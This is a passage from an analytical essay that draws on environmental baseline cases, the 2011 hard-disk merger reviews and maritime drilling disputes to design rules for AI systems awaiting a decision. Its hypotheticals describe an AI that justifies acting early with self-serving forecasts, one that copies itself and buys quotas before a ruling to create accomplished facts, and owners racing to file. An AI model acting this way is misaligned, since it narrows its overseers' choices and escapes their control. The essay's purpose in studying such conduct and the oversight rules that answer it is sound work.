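The court did not require BLM to be certain, accepted that agencies may choose between conflicting evidence, and did not fault BLM for declining to use a particular computer model. It distinguished a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court allowed nuclear regulators to assume that buried waste would never leak. That assumption played a limited part in the regulators' decision, they had overstated the environmental effects overall, and the question was at the frontier of science. BLM's assumption was central to its choice and understated the harm. Judge Baldock noted in a separate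 opinion that BLM's assumption was also a matter of basic economics, which needs no special scientific expertise.

WildEarth Guardians won, and the court ordered BLM to redo its analysis. But it left the leases in force, partly because companies were already mining three of the four tracts by the time it ruled, seven years after BLM's final statement.

### Oil that people abroad would burn

*Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt*, decided by the Ninth Circuit in 2020, concerned Hilcorp's plan to extract about 120 million barrels of oil over 15 to 20 years from the Liberty site, off the coast of Alaska. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) used modelling to estimate that the project would lead to emissions equivalent to 64.57 million metric tons of carbon dioxide, compared with 89.94 million under the no-action alternative. These estimates implied that refusing permission would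 be worse for the climate, because the replacement oil would travel further and come from places with weaker environmental standards.

Conservation groups first objected that BOEM had used different methods for the two options. It had added up the emissions from Liberty's oil if the project was approved, but used a market model to estimate the emissions from replacement oil if it was refused. The court saw no problem with this, because BOEM could have subtracted the replacement oil's emissions from the project's and found the same difference.

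| Treatment of the replacement oil | Drill at Liberty | Refuse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as an effect of refusing | 64.57 | 89.94 | 25.37 |
| Subtracted as a benefit of drilling | −25.37 | 0 | 25.37 |

The groups' second objection succeeded. BOEM's model assumed that people outside the United States would use the same amount of oil with or without Liberty's oil. But the extra oil would lower the world price a little, and people abroad would then burn more. BOEM knew this but left the effect out, saying that it would be very small and that the agency lacked reliable information to measure it.

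An effect that is very small in the world market can still determine the result of the comparison. BOEM's figures imply about 0.54 tons of emissions per barrel of Liberty oil. At that rate, the supposed climate advantage of drilling would disappear if refusing the project reduced foreign consumption by about 47 million barrels over the project's life, which is as much oil as the world uses in about half a day.

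The Ninth Circuit held that the nature of the effect was foreseeable even if its size was not, so BOEM had to either estimate it or explain thoroughly why it couldn't. Researchers had already made such estimates for the Keystone XL pipeline, and one study found that emissions would increase four times as much as predicted by a model that left out the world market. BOEM called these studies simplistic, but in its own model it assumed nearly constant demand for oil and gas over 40 to 70 years and an unlimited supply of foreign oil. The judges saw no reason to consider those assumptions more reliable. They set aside the approval, partly because of separate flaws in the assessment of the project's effects on polar bears.

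BLM ignored how buyers in general would respond to the price, and BOEM ignored how foreign buyers would. Both omissions made a refusal look pointless or even harmful. A waiting AI whose owner would gain from an early start has the same reason to search harder for people who would take its place than for people who would simply use less.

### The rule against acting early

The no-action alternative helped agencies compare their options, while a separate rule, section 1506.1 of the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations, covered conduct before the decision. Until the agency issued its record of decision, neither the agency nor the applicant could take any step on the proposal that would harm the environment or limit the choice of reasonable alternatives. A step could break the rule without doing any physical damage. The Council gave the example of an applicant who commits money to a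 project too soon, which makes a refusal harder. Applicants could still do the planning and design work needed for a permit application.

If an agency learned that an applicant was about to act before a decision was made, it had to warn the applicant that it would take strong steps to prevent this. It could ask a court for an injunction or tell the applicant that it would stop processing the application. Stopping is easy for the agency and withholds the permit the applicant is waiting for.

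The Council also limited what an agency could start while it was still reviewing a whole programme. The agency could take a major action that was part of the programme only if the action was justified independently of the programme, had its own adequate impact statement and would not prejudice the final decision.

The rule applied regardless of what others would do, so a mining company could not start digging early just because a rival was about to dig. This ruled out the kind of excuse that let A and B empty the reserve tank. The rule also suggests that an AI waiting for a decision, such as A, should tell the council what it expects the farmers and B to do, but should not use that forecast to decide whether to switch on its own pump.

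But the rule covered only steps on the proposal itself, so the two Wyoming mines could keep digging the coal they had already leased, and mines elsewhere could expand. It also stopped applying once the agency had decided, even if someone was about to challenge the decision in court. That is why companies were already mining the disputed tracts when the Tenth Circuit ruled. An AI that resumes work as soon as it hears the council's answer could create the same problem if anyone can still appeal.

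### The law in 2026

Section 1506.1 no longer exists. In 2024 another appeals court held that the Council had no authority to issue binding regulations, according to Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026). In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order directing the Council to write them. The Council removed all its NEPA regulations in April 2025 and confirmed the removal in January 2026 (Council on Environmental Quality, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, 2026). It has also withdrawn the 1981 guidance that contained the railroad example.

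The Act itself remains in force, and agencies still have to study feasible alternatives and use reliable data. Since Congress amended it in 2023, the Act has also mentioned the no-action alternative and required an analysis of any negative environmental effects of not going ahead. That would seem to cover the trucks in the Council's example. The law firm Pillsbury notes that each agency's own procedures are now the main framework for most other matters. Whether an applicant must wait for a decision before acting therefore depends on which agency is deciding and which permit laws apply.

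In May 2025, the Supreme Court narrowed the review of indirect effects in a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. All eight justices who took part ruled for the agency that had approved the railway, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. The Court held that the agency did not have to consider the effects of separate projects upstream and downstream, such as new wells and refineries. It also told judges to defer to agencies' choices about the scope and detail of a review if those choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness" (quoted in the National Law Review).

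Lawyers disagree about how much the decision changes. The Council on Environmental Quality calls it a landmark, while Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* finds little new in it. The Liberty ruling looks vulnerable because it required BOEM to estimate what people abroad would burn, and judges today would probably leave that choice to the agency. The coal ruling seems more secure because the court objected to BLM's reasoning, not the scope of its study. BLM had chosen to predict what other mines would do and had based its decision on that prediction. Judges must now defer more to agencies, but only when the agencies' conclusions are reasonable. An agency may now be free to leave other people's conduct out of its review, but it could then hardly use that conduct to justify an approval.

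The Utah case was also about the effects of building a railway, and the Court did not have to decide what an agency must predict if it refuses one.

### What an AI's forecast would need

Suppose A draws 10 units of water over ten weeks and tells the council that this makes no difference, because B would take whatever A left. By the standard in the coal case, A would have to show that B could and would draw an extra 10 units. If B normally draws 2 units a week and can pump at most 2.4, it can take only 4 of the 10 units, and the other 6 stay in the reservoir. The best evidence would be B's meter readings from a week when A's pump was out of order. If B drew no more than usual that week, A's claim is probably false.

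A would also have to include everyone whose behaviour might change, which BOEM failed to do. A's claim would be stronger if a fuller reservoir led the farmers to pump more, and weaker if A's pumping led them to draw more for fear of running short. Where A cannot quantify a response, it should state which way the effect would go and explain what information is missing. It should not enter zero, because that would imply it had found no effect. A should also be as sceptical of assumptions that favour its owner as of those that don't.

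The judges held BLM to the reasons in its written record and ignored the better ones that Wyoming offered later. A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything after the fact, so A's forecast should carry little weight unless A recorded it, with its evidence, before acting. Someone with a different interest should also see the forecast in time to object. WildEarth Guardians identified the flaw in BLM's reasoning at the draft stage, years before any judge did. But an AI could make a forecast and act on it within seconds, leaving the farmers no chance to comment.

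The comparison with the nuclear waste case could guide how closely a guess about B is checked. A rough guess would be enough if it affected only a minor detail of A's report. More care would be needed if the guess decided whether A's pumping counted as harmless, and more still if every error in it favoured A's owner.

A does have one advantage over BLM. BLM had to predict a market with many mines and power companies, while A has to predict only one other system and can ask B's owner what B will do. If the owner commits B to waiting, A's claim that B would take the water is wrong, and no forecast is needed to show it.

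## Two hard-disk mergers filed one day apart

In the coal case, other mines could expand regardless of what BLM decided. When two mergers in the same market are pending at once, both must wait for permission, so the companies are in much the same position as A and B. The authority has to decide whether the baseline for each deal includes the other.

Large companies that want to merge must usually notify a competition authority and wait for its approval, called clearance. In the European Union, Article 7 of the Merger Regulation forbids them to complete the deal before then, and the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of their annual turnover if they do. They must wait partly because a merger is hard to undo once the companies have combined their factories and staff.

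The Commission judges a merger by comparing the competition expected with it to the competition expected without it. It normally starts from the market on the day the companies filed, which is a frozen baseline, but it may add changes that it can reasonably predict. Choosing the baseline is harder when one of those changes is another merger that the Commission hasn't ruled on yet.

### Five suppliers in April 2011

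In early 2011, Seagate, Western Digital, Hitachi, Toshiba and Samsung were the world's five hard-disk suppliers. On 7 March, Western Digital signed and announced an agreement to buy Hitachi's disk business, and three days later it began confidential talks with the Commission. Seagate began its own talks with the Commission on 14 March about buying Samsung's disk business. On 19 April, it signed the purchase agreement, announced it and formally notified the Commission. Western Digital notified the Commission of its deal on 20 April.

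Toshiba did not make 3.5-inch disks for desktop computers, so that market had one supplier fewer.

| | Suppliers of all hard disks | Suppliers of 3.5-inch desktop disks |
|---|---|---|
| Before either deal | 5 | 4 |
| After Seagate buys Samsung's business | 4 | 3 |
| After both deals | 3 | 2 |

If the Commission had measured each deal against the market of early April, it would have seen each one cut the number of suppliers from five to four. Nobody would have examined the three-supplier market that the two deals produced together. The owners of A and B make the same mistake when each treats the water the other left in the reservoir as spare.

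The Commission avoided this with a rule that gives priority to the deal filed first. The European Commission's *Case No COMP/M.6214* (2011), the decision on Seagate, starts from five independent suppliers and leaves out Western Digital's plans. The European Commission's *Case No COMP/M.6203* (2011), the decision on Western Digital, starts from four suppliers because it treats Seagate and Samsung as already combined.

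Western Digital's deal had been public for six weeks when Seagate filed, so the Commission could easily have predicted it. The Commission left the deal out of its baseline because it considered that the first company to file a harmless merger is entitled to approval, and that later filings which also need approval cannot take that away. The Commission describes its baseline as a forecast with some limits, but a rule about what each company was due decided this case.

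The Commission opened in-depth investigations of both deals on 30 May, when it was only assuming that Seagate's purchase would go through. It approved that purchase without conditions on 19 October, so the assumption had become a fact by the time it ruled on Western Digital's on 23 November. A merge queue for code works in the same order.

Western Digital got its approval only by agreeing to sell much of what it was buying. According to Agence Europe's *WD acquisition of Viviti cleared subject to conditions* (2011), the sale covered a factory that made 3.5-inch disks, the rights to the technology, staff and a supply of components. Toshiba was the buyer, so the desktop market kept three suppliers.

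### How the United States and China handled the same deals

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the two deals together, looking at the effect of each one separately and then of both. It found a problem only in desktop disks, where the two deals together would probably harm competition. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2012), customers for these disks generally wanted at least three suppliers, but only two would have remained.

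The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then had to choose which deal to challenge. In a statement on both deals, it compared the two markets that could result if only one went ahead. Blocking Western Digital's deal would leave Western Digital, Hitachi and a combined Seagate and Samsung, while blocking Seagate's would leave Seagate, Samsung and a combined Western Digital and Hitachi. People in the industry had named Hitachi as a main cause of the fierce price competition of 2010, while Samsung had struggled to compete. An independent Hitachi would therefore do more to hold prices down, so the FTC cleared Seagate's deal and challenged Western Digital's.

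The FTC settled the challenge by requiring Western Digital to sell Hitachi's desktop business to Toshiba. The business included sixteen production lines, which could make more than 20 million disks a year. Western Digital also had to make disks for Toshiba at cost until Toshiba could make its own.

China's Ministry of Commerce reached a different result. According to Jones Day's *China Conditionally Approves Seagate Acquisition of Samsung Hard Drive Business*, the ministry counted five suppliers when it reviewed Seagate's deal and decided that losing one would make it easier for the rest to coordinate. In December 2011 it let Seagate buy Samsung's business, but only if Seagate ran the business as an independent competitor with its own prices and sales staff.

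That condition affected the baseline for the next decision. Ning, Ji and Yin (2012), three lawyers writing about the Western Digital case, concluded that the ministry seemed to count Seagate and Samsung as two competitors, although one now owned the other. China had ordered them to stay apart, so five suppliers remained. In March 2012 it approved Western Digital's purchase on similar terms. Western Digital had to keep the research, production, purchasing and marketing of Hitachi's business as they were before the deal, and it also had to sell the 3.5-inch assets.

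| Authority | Baseline for Seagate's deal | Baseline for Western Digital's deal | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Five suppliers | Four suppliers | Western Digital sells 3.5-inch assets |
| FTC | Each deal alone, and both together | The same | Western Digital sells desktop assets |
| China's ministry | Five suppliers | Apparently still five | Both buyers keep the purchased business separate, and Western Digital sells 3.5-inch assets |

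The law firm Jones Day, in *Lessons from China's Merger Review Decisions Learned in Recent Hard Drive Acquisitions* (2012), compared China's terms to a temporary ban, because the buyers owned businesses they could not control. It argued that if the deals were harmful, the logical course was to prohibit them. It also doubted that the market would change much before the companies could ask for release, after one year for Seagate and two for Western Digital. The ministry didn't lift or modify the conditions until October 2015, almost four years after the first decision (Skadden, 2015). The conditions in effect preserved the pre-merger status quo for much longer than the reviews had.

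### Why the Commission uses the filing date

The Commission's main argument for using the filing date is certainty. The Merger Regulation requires the Commission to examine each filing as soon as it arrives, and the deadlines run from that date. The date is easy to check and cannot change later, so each filing has a single baseline that leads to one answer.

The date of signing would be less reliable, because the Commission may not know that a contract exists. If two other companies produced a contract with an earlier date when the Commission had nearly finished with one merger, it would have to start again from a different market. This could happen even after it had announced its decision. If the date of the first confidential talks counted instead, companies would rush to start talks long before they had a proper plan, just to reserve a place, because they can begin talks whenever they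 like.

The main alternative was to review the two mergers jointly, as the FTC did. The Commission objected that it might then have to choose which one to prohibit, and the regulation gives no criteria for choosing. It might also block both because they were harmful together, even though either one alone would have been acceptable.

The FTC's reasoning partly answers this. The agency did find a criterion, how much competition each target would provide if it stayed independent, and it blocked neither deal outright. But the criterion depends on a forecast of how two businesses would have performed, and a company that loses because of the forecast will dispute it. The priority rule doesn't require anyone to compare the two businesses.

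### Western Digital's objections

Western Digital changed its position. On 12 May, it told the Commission that legal and policy arguments overwhelmingly favoured considering the two deals in parallel. After the Commission rejected this, Western Digital asked for its deal to be considered first, because it had signed, announced and begun talks before Seagate. It also complained that it had planned its deal as a reduction from five suppliers to four, and that the Commission had let it keep believing this while knowing about Seagate's plans.

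The Commission replied that it had a duty of confidentiality. Seagate and Samsung were publicly traded, and investors did not yet know about their deal. The Commission also pointed to published decisions from 2007 and 2008, on travel companies and makers of digital maps, in which it had already used the filing date. Some older cases supported Western Digital. In two oil mergers of 2001, for example, the Commission had considered the deals together at the earlier stages, though its final decisions did not mention this.

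In August, Western Digital asked the EU's General Court to annul the assumption that Seagate's deal would go first. The Commission argued that a company can't challenge a decision that merely opens an investigation.

Western Digital's best point seems to be about how the filing order came about. It talked with the Commission for 41 days before filing, while Seagate talked for 36. Western Digital said the Commission asked it during those talks for more information than the official form required. If so, the authority that applies the rule can influence who comes first, even when it treats both sides fairly. Seagate also knew about Western Digital's plans from 7 March, while its own plans stayed secret until the day it filed. Neither decision suggests that Seagate hurried for this reason, but the rule rewards companies that keep quiet and file quickly.

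IT World Canada reported that Western Digital would probably have made no concessions if it had filed a day earlier, and Western Digital said much the same. The FTC's analysis gives some reason to doubt this. It found that Samsung would have done little to keep prices down in competition with Seagate and a combined Western Digital and Hitachi, so the Commission might have asked for a sale even if the Western Digital deal had come first.

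The order would have mattered a great deal to Seagate, though. Competition authorities often measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. The Chinese ministry put the shares for all hard disks at 33% for Seagate, 29% for Western Digital, 18% for Hitachi and 10% each for Toshiba and Samsung.

| Order of the deals | At the start | After one deal | After both |
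|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate first | 2,454 | 3,114 | 4,158 |
| Western Digital first | 2,454 | 3,498 | 4,158 |

Seagate's deal adds 660 points and Western Digital's adds 1,044, regardless of which is filed first. The filing order changes only the level from which the authority starts. In 2011 the priority rule and the FTC's joint review both put the burden on Western Digital, partly by luck, because the larger addition happened to come second. If Western Digital had filed first, the Commission would have judged Seagate's smaller deal as the step from three desktop suppliers to two.

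### Whether the rule still holds

The Commission used the priority rule again for three mergers of seed and pesticide companies. It approved Dow's merger with DuPont in March 2017, ChemChina's purchase of Syngenta in April 2017 and Bayer's purchase of Monsanto in March 2018. It assessed the Bayer deal against the market as changed by the two earlier mergers, taking into account the businesses those companies had agreed to sell. The conditions on one deal therefore become part of the baseline for the next, as they did in China.

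The Commission is replacing its merger guidelines from 2004 and 2008. The April 2026 draft covers baselines in much more detail than the old text, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Draft of the New EU Merger Guidelines* (2026). The usual benchmark is still the market before the merger, but the Commission can consider expected changes in suitable cases. Gleiss Lutz expected the final version around the end of 2026 or the start of 2027, and The Business Times' *Europe rewrites merger playbook in bid to rival US, China* reports that adoption is imminent.

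Gleiss Lutz doesn't mention the priority rule, but it notes that the Merger Regulation itself is not changing. The Commission derives the rule from the deadlines in that regulation, so the rule probably still holds. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which could read the regulation differently.

### What AI systems would need

Under a similar rule, A and B would not need to forecast each other's actions. Suppose the council accepts applications to draw water before its ruling, as long as the level stays at 50 or above. The farmers will draw 30 units, which leaves 20 for A and B. A applies for 10 and B for 20.

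| How the council handles the applications | A gets | B gets | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A files first | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| B files first | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Joint review, both refused | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Joint review, shares in proportion | 6.7 | 13.3 | 50 |

Every method protects the council's options regardless of the order of filing. But the order matters to the owners, and A's owner would lose everything by filing a second too late.

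For a priority rule to work, the systems would need a single register that records each application and when it arrived. The hard-disk companies had no such register across borders. Western Digital filed in China on 2 April 2011 and Seagate on 19 May, the reverse of their order in Brussels. If both authorities had applied a first-come rule, each company would have been first with one of them. A and B could face the same problem if one applied to the district and the other to an office upstream.

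The register would also have to give the systems enough information to plan. Western Digital asked to see the Commission's file on Seagate, and the Commission refused because outsiders generally have no right to a file in an open case. A register for AI systems could publish how much water each system has applied for and keep the owner's reasons private.

Someone would need authority over both owners. The FTC worked closely with ten other competition authorities on these mergers, yet China still imposed terms that the others had not. The companies met every authority's demands, which was possible because the demands were compatible. But two AI systems under separate supervisors might receive orders that cannot both be carried out.

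A place in the queue matters only if applicants have a duty to wait. If B could pump first and apply later, A's earlier filing would not help it once the water had gone. Companies wait mainly because they could be fined, but an AI system has no money of its own to lose. The council would have to fine its owner, or fit the pumps with a lock that opens only for an approved amount.

Waiting also needs a deadline. Western Digital had agreed to pay a $250 million fee if its deal did not close by 7 March 2012, according to The Register's *Stop the wedding! WD, Hitachi GST told to wait a day* (2012), and the last major approval came only two days before that. A fee that large gives an owner a strong reason to look for a way around the duty to wait.

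Races to file would probably be worse among AI systems. A company has to negotiate a deal and gather a lot of information before its filing counts, which limits how early it can apply. An AI could complete the paperwork in seconds and apply for water its owner might never use. Announcing plans in advance, as Shah's idea about expectations would suggest, would also be unwise for A's owner if B could read the announcement and file first.

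The council could reduce the race by reviewing each week's applications together. Seagate and Western Digital would then have been in the same group, and neither would have gained from filing a day earlier. The council would still treat applications filed just before and just after the weekly cut-off differently, and it would need a criterion for choosing within each group, such as equal proportions or the most urgent need. It could also cancel approvals that an owner doesn't use.

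China's conditions suggest a way to reduce the disadvantage of waiting. A could pump its 10 units into a separate tank and leave them there until the council rules. A's owner would know the water was available, and the council could still order A to put it back.

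## Oil drilling in disputed waters before the boundary is drawn

Seagate and Western Digital waited because a regulator could fine them if they didn't. States that claim the same stretch of seabed have no regulator above them, and they may negotiate for years before asking judges to draw a boundary. Until then, each state tends to treat its own claim as the status quo. A state that licenses an oil company to drill regards the drilling as ordinary business in its own waters, while the neighbouring state sees a foreign company taking its oil.

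These baselines are incompatible, and the rightful baseline is no help in choosing between them. The farmers at the reservoir had a legal quota, so the council could work out how much water they were entitled to. In a boundary dispute, the pending decision will determine what each state is entitled to, so the law needs interim duties that both states can follow without knowing where the line will run.

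The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea sets out those duties in articles 74(3) and 83(3), which use the same words for a coastal state's economic zone and for its continental shelf, the seabed off its coast. Until the states agree on a boundary, they must "make every effort" to reach provisional arrangements, such as running an oilfield together, and "not to jeopardize or hamper the reaching of the final agreement". Judges at ITLOS, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, treat both as duties of conduct, so a state has to try but needn't succeed. A provisional arrangement would be a joint baseline. It has no effect on the final boundary, so a state can share an oilfield for years without weakening its claim.

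Neither article lists the activities that would hamper an agreement, so judges have had to work this out from one dispute to the next.

### One well between Guyana and Suriname

In 1989 the presidents of Guyana and Suriname agreed that their oil agencies should find a way to use a disputed area jointly. A memorandum in 1991 called for talks within thirty days, but Suriname never sent anyone. In 1999 CGX, a small Canadian company with a licence from Guyana, surveyed the area and announced that it had permission to drill. Suriname heard about the drilling plans secondhand rather than from Guyana.

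Suriname protested the work in May 2000, and Guyana replied that all of it was inside its own territory. On 2 June, Guyana invited Suriname to send a delegation within 24 hours. Hours later, Surinamese gunboats ordered the rig to leave. According to IPS, both countries massed troops and came very close to war. According to *Guyana v Suriname*, three years of talks failed, and Guyana took the dispute to arbitration in February 2004.

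The United Nations' *Award in the arbitration regarding the delimitation of the maritime boundary* (2007) classifies activities by whether they change the seabed permanently. A seismic survey, which sends sound waves through the seabed to find out where oil might be, leaves the seabed as it was, so a state may do one without its neighbour's consent. Extracting oil requires an agreement because it changes the seabed permanently, and so does exploratory drilling because it may do permanent damage.

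They wanted to keep either state from permanently affecting the other's rights by acting alone, but boundary disputes last so long that a ban on all activity would stifle economic development. They also relied on a 1976 case in which the International Court of Justice refused to stop Turkish surveys in waters that Greece claimed. The surveys posed no risk of physical damage to the seabed, set up no installations and took no oil.

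Physical change matters to the arbitrators because drilling can make the other state believe, rightly or wrongly, that its position has worsened, and that state may then be less willing to settle. The test measures this effect indirectly, but it is much easier to apply than trying to establish what negotiators were thinking.

The arbitrators declared that both states had broken both duties. Guyana had authorised the well without consulting Suriname, and announcements in the press did not count as notice. Guyana could have given Suriname official details of the plan, sought its cooperation, and offered to let it observe the work and share the results and any income. Suriname had neglected the earlier talks and then threatened force, although it could have started proceedings and asked for an urgent order. In the terms used for the gridworld agents, Suriname interfered, and the arbitrators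 found this unlawful even though the action it stopped was also a breach.

Guyana won the part of the sea where this happened. It was still at fault for authorising the well, but neither state had to pay the other.

### An order that barred only new drilling

Ghana had licensed oil exploration for decades near what it regarded as its customary boundary with Côte d'Ivoire. Côte d'Ivoire proposed a different boundary in February 2009 and asked Ghana in 2009, 2011 and 2014 to suspend work in the disputed area, but Ghana continued. Its largest project there was TEN, a group of oilfields run by the company Tullow. Plans for TEN included up to 24 wells, with first oil in mid-2016.

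Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire agreed in December 2014 to let a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) draw their maritime boundary. On 27 February 2015, Côte d'Ivoire asked the chamber to halt all of Ghana's oil work in the disputed waters until it gave judgment, which Tullow Oil (2015) expected towards the end of 2017. Such an interim order, called provisional measures, binds the parties before the chamber decides who is right.

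ITLOS's *Special Chamber Prescribes Provisional Measures* (2015) explains that Côte d'Ivoire had to show only that its claim was plausible and that it faced an imminent risk of irreparable harm. The judges did not have to predict the winner. This makes the procedure a better model for a waiting AI than Kavanaugh's estimate of which side will probably win, because a claim can be plausible whatever the decision-maker decides.

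The judges found that the planned drilling posed this risk. If the area turned out to be Ivorian, money could compensate for some of the loss but could never restore the seabed. But stopping would cost Ghana and the oil companies a great deal of money, and abandoned equipment could deteriorate and pollute the sea. So on 25 April the judges barred new drilling but let Ghana continue work on wells where drilling had already taken place. Ghana also had to monitor its activities and make sure that nobody used unpublished information about the seabed to Côte d'Ivoire's disadvantage.

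The judges in effect froze the number of wells but let work on each existing one continue. This baseline differs from a frozen one, which would have stopped the existing wells, and from a predicted one, which would have allowed the new wells that Ghana had planned. Marine Technology News reported that, according to Tullow's spokesman, the TEN project could go ahead.

The parties soon disagreed about what "new" meant. Ghana had drilled eleven wells in the TEN field before the order, including Nt07, which was meant to inject water to improve production. In July 2015 the company resumed drilling Nt07, and according to Côte d'Ivoire it cut through nearly 1,400 more metres of rock in 24 days. Côte d'Ivoire argued that any cutting of rock not in progress on 25 April was new drilling, while Ghana argued that only drilling a new well counted. The judges accepted Ghana's reading, so Ghana could deepen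 wells that existed on the day of the order.

The judges were also lenient about Ghana's delay in sharing information. Côte d'Ivoire asked for details of the work in July 2015. Ghana answered questions at a meeting that September but handed over the rest only in October 2016, after the chamber's president had written to it. The judges did not regard the delay as a breach. An interim order may be binding, but here the judges relied on Ghana for most of their information about its activities.

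### Whether Ghana should have waited

In its final judgment of 23 September 2017, the chamber dismissed every complaint against Ghana. It reasoned that where two claims overlap, both states have a title to the area, and only the decision gives one of them priority. A state that acts in good faith before the decision therefore doesn't violate the other's rights, even if the judges later give the other state the area where it was working. The chamber thus rejected Côte d'Ivoire's argument that its rights to the seabed had existed all along, that a judgment would merely reveal where they lay, and that any Ghanaian well on the Ivorian side had therefore violated those rights from the start of drilling.

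The remaining question was whether Ghana had breached its duty not to hamper an agreement. Ghana argued that it had not disturbed the status quo, because its decades of oil work "are the status quo". The judges did not adopt this argument, and had already rejected the claim that Côte d'Ivoire had tacitly accepted a boundary. But they treated the long practice as relevant. They also held that Côte d'Ivoire could not complain about the lack of provisional arrangements, because it had never proposed any and had only demanded that Ghana stop.

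ITLOS found that Ghana did not hamper an agreement, for two reasons. First, Ghana had eventually complied with the order against new drilling, although the judges would have preferred it to stop when Côte d'Ivoire first asked. Second, all of Ghana's oil work had taken place in an area that the judgment gave to Ghana, whereas Côte d'Ivoire had complained about activities "in the Ivorian maritime area".

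In *Separate Opinion of Judge Paik*, Paik (2017) explains that he voted with the other judges only because of that wording, and that he thought Ghana had broken its duty. He counted at least 30 drilling operations by Ghana and its contractors between 2010 and 2014, while the two governments were negotiating. Côte d'Ivoire could not prove that the drilling had affected the talks, but Paik thought it reasonable to assume that such large investments had left Ghana little room to compromise.

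Paik's strongest objection is to using the final boundary as a defence. The duty applies while nobody knows where the line will run, so a state can't use the line to decide how to behave. If a favourable judgment excuses the drilling afterwards, a state that expects to win has little reason to wait. The 2007 arbitrators avoided this problem by faulting Guyana for one well even though the area turned out to be Guyanese.

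The two rulings are also hard to reconcile on interim orders. The arbitrators reasoned that anything harmful enough to justify an interim order would easily count as hampering an agreement. In 2015 the ITLOS judges found Ghana's planned drilling harmful enough for such an order, yet in 2017 they found that Ghana had not breached its duty of restraint. Paik would not have inferred a breach from the grounds for an interim order, because an interim order protects rights and the duty of restraint protects negotiations. Paik treats lasting physical change as one factor among several, and thinks even a survey may breach the duty if it causes serious tension.

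In a later case between Somalia and Kenya, the ICJ found no breach, partly for lack of evidence. According to Mwananchi, Somalia complained that drilling might alter the status quo. The ICJ's *Maritime Delimitation (Judgment)* (2021) applies much the same test as the 2007 award, which is whether drilling could have led to permanent physical change. But the documents did not give the precise location of drilling in one licensed area, and Somalia had no evidence that drilling had ever happened in another. The judges also took into account that Kenya had suspended its activities in 2016 and offered to make provisional arrangements.

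### Why starting first pays

There is a good case for treating ongoing activity more leniently. People sign contracts and hire staff because nobody has objected, and a neighbour who can stop all this just by announcing a claim has a great deal of power. Côte d'Ivoire changed its proposed boundary three times between 2009 and 2014, and the disputed area changed each time. Judge Mensah, in a separate opinion quoted in The Business Analyst's *…As Côte d'Ivoire fails to Halt Next Project* (2015), approved of how the interim order took account of Ghana's long record of work in the area.

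But the reliance argument covers only what Ghana did before it knew of the dispute. Paik accepts that Ghana once had reason to think that Côte d'Ivoire consented, but only until February 2009 at the latest. According to Côte d'Ivoire, drilling in the TEN field began on 26 January 2009. If the judges had used February 2009 to separate ongoing from new activity, almost all of the TEN drilling would have counted as new. They used the date of their own order instead, so six years of work that Ghana did knowing about the dispute counted as ongoing.

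In the reservoir example, a cautious party can lose out. Suppose A stops pumping when the question goes to the council, and B does not. Some weeks later, the council forbids new pumping but lets existing pumping continue. B can keep drawing 2 units a week, but A cannot restart. If the owners expect such an order, both will make sure their pumps are running when it comes.

Ghana kept the oilfields because of where the ITLOS judges drew the boundary, not because it had drilled there first. The judges refused to treat the limits of the two states' oil licences as the boundary, because that would have penalised a state for its caution. Starting early gained Ghana permission to continue drilling until the boundary was decided, and probably a stronger position in negotiations. Drilling of this kind is an accomplished fact, meaning an act that comes before a decision and narrows what can still be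 decided. The judges could still have given the area to Côte d'Ivoire, but its seabed would already have been drilled. The US rule against narrowing the alternatives would have barred such drilling whether or not it was already under way.

The judges' two reasons for letting work continue also deserve different weight. Rusting equipment is dangerous whoever is to blame, so somebody has to maintain it. Financial loss is a weaker reason if the company spent the money after it knew about the dispute, because otherwise anyone could get an exemption by investing quickly. An order could allow maintenance without allowing the owner to expand or profit.

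### Orders for systems that act faster than judges

The ITLOS judges ruled 57 days after Côte d'Ivoire's request, which is quick for a court. At the pace Côte d'Ivoire reported for Nt07, a company could drill more than 3,000 metres in that time. AI systems can do far more in 57 days, especially if they can copy themselves.

Suppose B stops pumping and starts buying the farmers' future water quotas. The council has not yet decided whether an AI system may hold quotas at all. B starts with one copy of itself making offers, and the number of copies doubles every two weeks. A's owner objects as soon as B starts, asks for an interim order four weeks later, and gets one eight weeks after that. The order lets existing copies continue but bars new ones.

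| Date that separates ongoing from new | Copies that may continue |
|---|---|
| A's owner objects | 1 |
| A's owner asks for an order | 4 |
| The council issues the order | 64 |

For an oil company, the difference between these dates might be a few wells, but here the latest date exempts nearly everything the order was meant to prevent. So for AI systems, "ongoing" should mean what a system was doing when its owner first learned of the dispute. The limit should also apply to the number of quotas B holds rather than the number of copies, since one copy could make more purchases, just as the Nt07 well could be drilled deeper.

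An earlier date does not help if B ignores it until the council meets. The owners could agree beforehand that a plausible objection triggers an automatic pause, and B could check for objections before each purchase, as SubmitQueue checks the main branch before each merge. A's owner could abuse this by objecting to everything B does, so the pause should expire after a few days unless the council extends it, and an owner who keeps making groundless objections should pay for the delay. B would also need a safe way to stop. If it owes farmers for quotas it has already bought, it should pay them but buy nothing more.

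Lasting physical change is too narrow a test for such systems. Buying quotas doesn't change the water level, but once farmers have spent the money and sold their equipment, the council can't easily return them to their earlier position. A seismic survey causes no lasting physical change either, but the ITLOS judges thought that knowledge of the seabed's resources could also do irreversible harm, so they restricted its use. Similarly, an AI system that reads a rival's confidential records can't be relied on to act as if it hadn't, particularly if its developer has trained it on them. A better test is whether the council could still choose each of its options, at about the same cost, after a waiting AI has acted.

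The arbitrators' advice to Guyana applies more directly. A's owner could give B's owner official notice of a plan, invite observers and share what it learns. But notice has to leave people time to respond, and Guyana's 24-hour invitation came far too late.

A also should not cancel B's purchases by itself, even if B seems to have plainly broken the rules, because A might be wrong about the breach and B might retaliate. That restriction is fair only if A's owner can get help quickly. Suriname could have asked for an urgent order, but the rig would have kept working while judges considered the request.

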